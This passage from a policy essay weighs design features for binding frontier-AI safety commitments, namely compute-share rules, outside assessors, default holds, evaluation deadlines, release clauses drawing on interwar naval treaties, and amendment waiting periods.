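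The drafters could avoid testing for ability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests making companies devote, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power to serving customers and 25 percent to safety research. Auditors can check those shares more easily than a model's abilities, but the rule would bind a company whether or not its models were dangerous.

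**Assessor.** An outside evaluator doesn't face the pressure that Karnofsky described inside Anthropic to find that models fall short of the trigger. But it needs access much like an employee's, so it learns secrets that competitors or foreign spies would want. Few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to.

**Default consequence.** With the hold in place from the start, the company has a strong reason to finish and test its safeguards. Under the old wording, it benefited from delay and uncertainty. But a false alarm would now stop research with the best model for months. The rule also needs an exception for safety work, which is hard to separate from capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish the code and results of most safety work so that outsiders could spot capabilities research done under the exception, but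 publication would also help rivals catch up.

**Deadline.** A deadline prevents an evaluation from continuing indefinitely while the company uses the model. Tight deadlines can lead to worse tests, which is why Anthropic lengthened the interval between its own evaluations in 2024. If the hold continues when the evaluator is late, nobody can defeat the rule by understaffing the evaluator, but an incompetent or hostile agency can block a model indefinitely. A court could have the power to end a hold after, say, six months.

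Under a release clause, the company can no longer excuse itself by pointing to competitors in general. Even after it is released from a commitment, it must keep its other safeguards, much as signatories that exceeded the 1936 tonnage limit still had to report their ships. The drawback is that proof of a competitor's capabilities may come late or never, because developers use their strongest models internally before outsiders hear of them. The naval powers had the same problem with *Yamato* and acted on suspicion. A regulator with evaluators inside every large American developer would have better information than they did, but not about developers in China.

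**Amendment rule.** The six-month wait would have blocked last-minute edits like Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025. It would also keep a badly chosen threshold in force for half a year, which is a long time in AI. The drafters could let the evaluator approve urgent corrections, but this could reopen the loophole.

The amendment rule is also weak if it appears only in the company's own policy, because the board can delete it along with the rest of the policy. To prevent that, the company would have to put the rule in a contract or a licence, or legislators would have to put it in a statute. Mistakes would then be harder to correct too, as the 180-day wait in the 1997 law on computer exports showed.
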